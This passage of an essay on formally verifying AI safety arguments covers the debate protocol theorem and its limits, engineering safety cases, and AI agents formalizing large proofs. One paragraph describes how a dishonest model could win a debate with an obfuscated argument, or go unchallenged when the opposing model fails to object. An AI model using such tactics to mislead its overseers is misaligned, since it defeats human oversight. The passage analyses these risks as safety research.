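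In their protocol, model A carries out the plan. Whenever a step calls for human judgment, A outputs the probability that a person would answer yes, and the protocol draws a yes with that probability. Model B can challenge any step. If it does, people answer that step's question repeatedly, and A wins if its probability was close to the share who said yes. If B never challenges a step, A's result stands.

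The theorem assumes that the plan itself is reliable. If people really answered every question, the plan would give the right verdict more than two thirds of the time. Under that assumption:

- If the right verdict is yes, an honest A gets it accepted with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does.
- If the right verdict is no, an honest B keeps the probability of acceptance to at most 2/5, whatever A does.

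For a plan with T steps, the honest model needs time proportional to K²T log T, and the number of human answers is proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the plan is to small changes in human judgment. If the probability of a yes changes by at most ε on each question, the plan's probability of a yes must change by less than Kε.

The theorem saves much human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Some natural plans don't meet this condition. Suppose a plan outputs yes only if people answer yes to all 1,000 of its questions, as when an argument needs all its premises. If the probability of a yes to each question falls from 1 to 0.999, the probability that the plan outputs yes falls to 37%. K must then be more than 630, so K² is about 400,000, far more than the plan's 1,000 questions. The paper also proves a simpler result, without K, for when people always answer the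 same question the same way.

The theorem describes only how the effort grows, so the total can be large even when K is small. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the paper, people would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times. These constants were not chosen for practical use, and the Lean version, which the paper says to trust if in doubt, has different ones.

According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of questions each participant asks. It does not cover memory use or other running time, and it takes the random draws as given, whereas in the paper the two models generate them together so that neither can cheat. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and formalizing it a useful exercise for learning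 the new version of Lean.

A question about Irving's announcement shows how hard a formal statement can be to read. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and that he should probably make the statement clearer. The paper gives soundness as 2/5, the highest allowed probability of accepting a wrong claim, while the announcement gave it as 3/5, the probability of rejecting one.

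### What the debate theorem leaves open

In the theorem, the right verdict is the one people would reach by answering every question. If people consistently overlook a certain flaw in studies, an honest A will predict that they overlook it and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate can work when human answers to some questions are wrong. This is the main worry for disputed premises about future AI systems.

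The honest model must also predict human answers very accurately, and its reasoning must be short enough that people could in principle check every step. Without that limit, a dishonest model may be able to win with an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol designed to address it. Barnes praised the protocol's mathematics but doubted that it solved her original examples.

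The theorem also does not establish that training will produce models that play well. In the scheme as described, people judge disputed steps only during training. Afterward, users trust A's output unless B objects, so the scheme fails if B does not object when it should. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) criticizes the assumption that the two models are equally able and that one is truthful, and develops protocols that need only one model.

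*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, divides the task between theorists and experimenters. Theorists would prove that a debate is honest once neither model can gain by changing its strategy, and experimenters would gather evidence that training had reached that point. A proof assistant could check the proof, but the claim about training concerns particular models and would enter the formal argument as a premise.

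Two later papers on AI similarly limit what they prove in Lean. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point (2026)*, which models penalties under the condition that human oversight of AI stays effective, proves seventeen theorems in Lean without axioms. The theorems cover only the part of the model that concerns order, such as which of two quantities is larger. Inequalities that require real analysis remain unchecked. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint (2026)* concerns coding agents that improve themselves, and reports that Lean checked its results with no added axioms. The paper states the statistical content of its results as hypotheses instead of deriving it. It also lists examples showing that its hypotheses can be met, which rules out theorems that are trivially true because their conditions can never hold.

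Both papers state the limits of what was checked. Li's formalization of utility theory, by contrast, presented a definition of an aligned system as a guarantee. The power-seeking theorems show that even a correct and carefully worded result may have little relevance to the systems people train.

Alignment theorists also have fewer formalized results to build on than mathematicians do. *lunatic at large's shortform* reports that game theory is "almost completely absent" from Mathlib and urges alignment researchers to write formal statements of their questions for AI systems to prove.

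### Safety arguments in engineering

Engineers have long had to argue that aircraft, medical devices and other dangerous systems are safe, and their experience is more relevant to AI developers than a proof about God. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real safety arguments. It includes circular reasoning, ambiguous language, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence.

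Formalization would help reviewers find unsupported assertions and some circular reasoning, but it would not reveal that engineers had left out a test that went badly.

In 2015, Patrick Graydon surveyed proposals to formalize safety arguments and found that evidence of a benefit was lacking. He also pointed out that fewer people can read formal logic than English, so formalizing an argument could exclude engineers who know the system well and would have noticed a mistake in the premises.

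John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield take a more favorable view. They want the reasoning steps in a safety argument to be deductive, so that a reviewer with a doubt has to trace it to a premise or to the evidence. Engineers would still use judgment to decide what a test result shows. This is a good reason to expect clearer reviews, but it is not the experimental evidence Graydon had asked for. Researchers could measure the benefit by planting known faults in both the evidence and the logic of safety arguments, then comparing how many faults engineers find with and without formal versions.

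### Formalization at industrial speed

In 2026, mathematicians had evidence that AI systems could formalize enormous proofs, but safety engineers had no comparable evidence. In September, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff wrote it in 24 days.

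A year earlier, such work took many people. *Simons Foundation's From Trust to Verification* describes a June 2025 workshop with 57 students and young researchers. Volunteers had been formalizing the prime number theorem on weekends, and participants finished the formalization by working eight hours a day for five days. AI agents have since formalized textbooks as well. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL (2026)* describes one such project and notes that the major libraries of formal proofs took communities years or decades to build.

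The labor of writing proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle to formalizing a long argument. It rarely was for conceptual arguments, because their proofs are short. The slow part of the work on Gödel's and Gewirth's arguments was choosing the axioms, and faster proof writing helps with this only indirectly, by letting people try more of them.

People also still have to compare the formal statements with the paper's original claims. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) includes this comparison in a workflow for papers in economics and computation. A language model writes the Lean code, Lean checks it, and people check that each formal statement matches the original claim, with help from a language model. Such papers mix theorems with claims about how people behave, so they may be a better guide to alignment work than pure mathematics.

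The formalization of the classification exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor and the theorem still held. Mathematicians had relied on the result for decades, so they had many chances to notice a fatal mistake. Most alignment arguments are recent, and far fewer people have tried to build on them. Checking them might therefore reveal more serious errors, but we cannot estimate how often from the mathematical record.

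### The errors that checking found

| What checking found | Example | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | Gödel's original axioms; Zalta's rules for expressions | Used Scott's existing repair; Zalta revised his theory |
| Missing premises | Gewirth's argument for rights | Added them to the argument |
| A claim that is too general | Modal collapse as a feature of every such ultrafilter | Narrowed the dispute to a definition |
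| A proof that relies on an unintended case | The empty collection in Gödel's argument | Restricted the axiom and proved the results again |
| Local mistakes in long proofs | The classification of finite simple groups | Corrected them, and the theorem stood |

In the first three rows, a prover or model finder supplied a contradiction, a gap or a counterexample. In the fourth, the software accepted the proof, but Benzmüller objected. No prover in these cases showed that a premise was false of the world.

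The record also does not show that machines find these errors more reliably than careful readers do. Sobel found the modal collapse without a computer, and Scott removed Gödel's contradiction without knowing it was there. But expert readers had missed that contradiction, and Zalta had overlooked the loophole in his own ban. Nobody gave logicians the same arguments and counted the errors they found in the time the machines took.

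The philosophical cases also come from a small group of researchers. Benzmüller, an expert in both the software and the arguments, took part in all the work described here on Gödel, Zalta and Gewirth. He could tell that a proof was too easy because he knew what Gödel had been trying to prove. A developer who receives hundreds of formalized arguments from an AI system may have nobody who knows each one that well.
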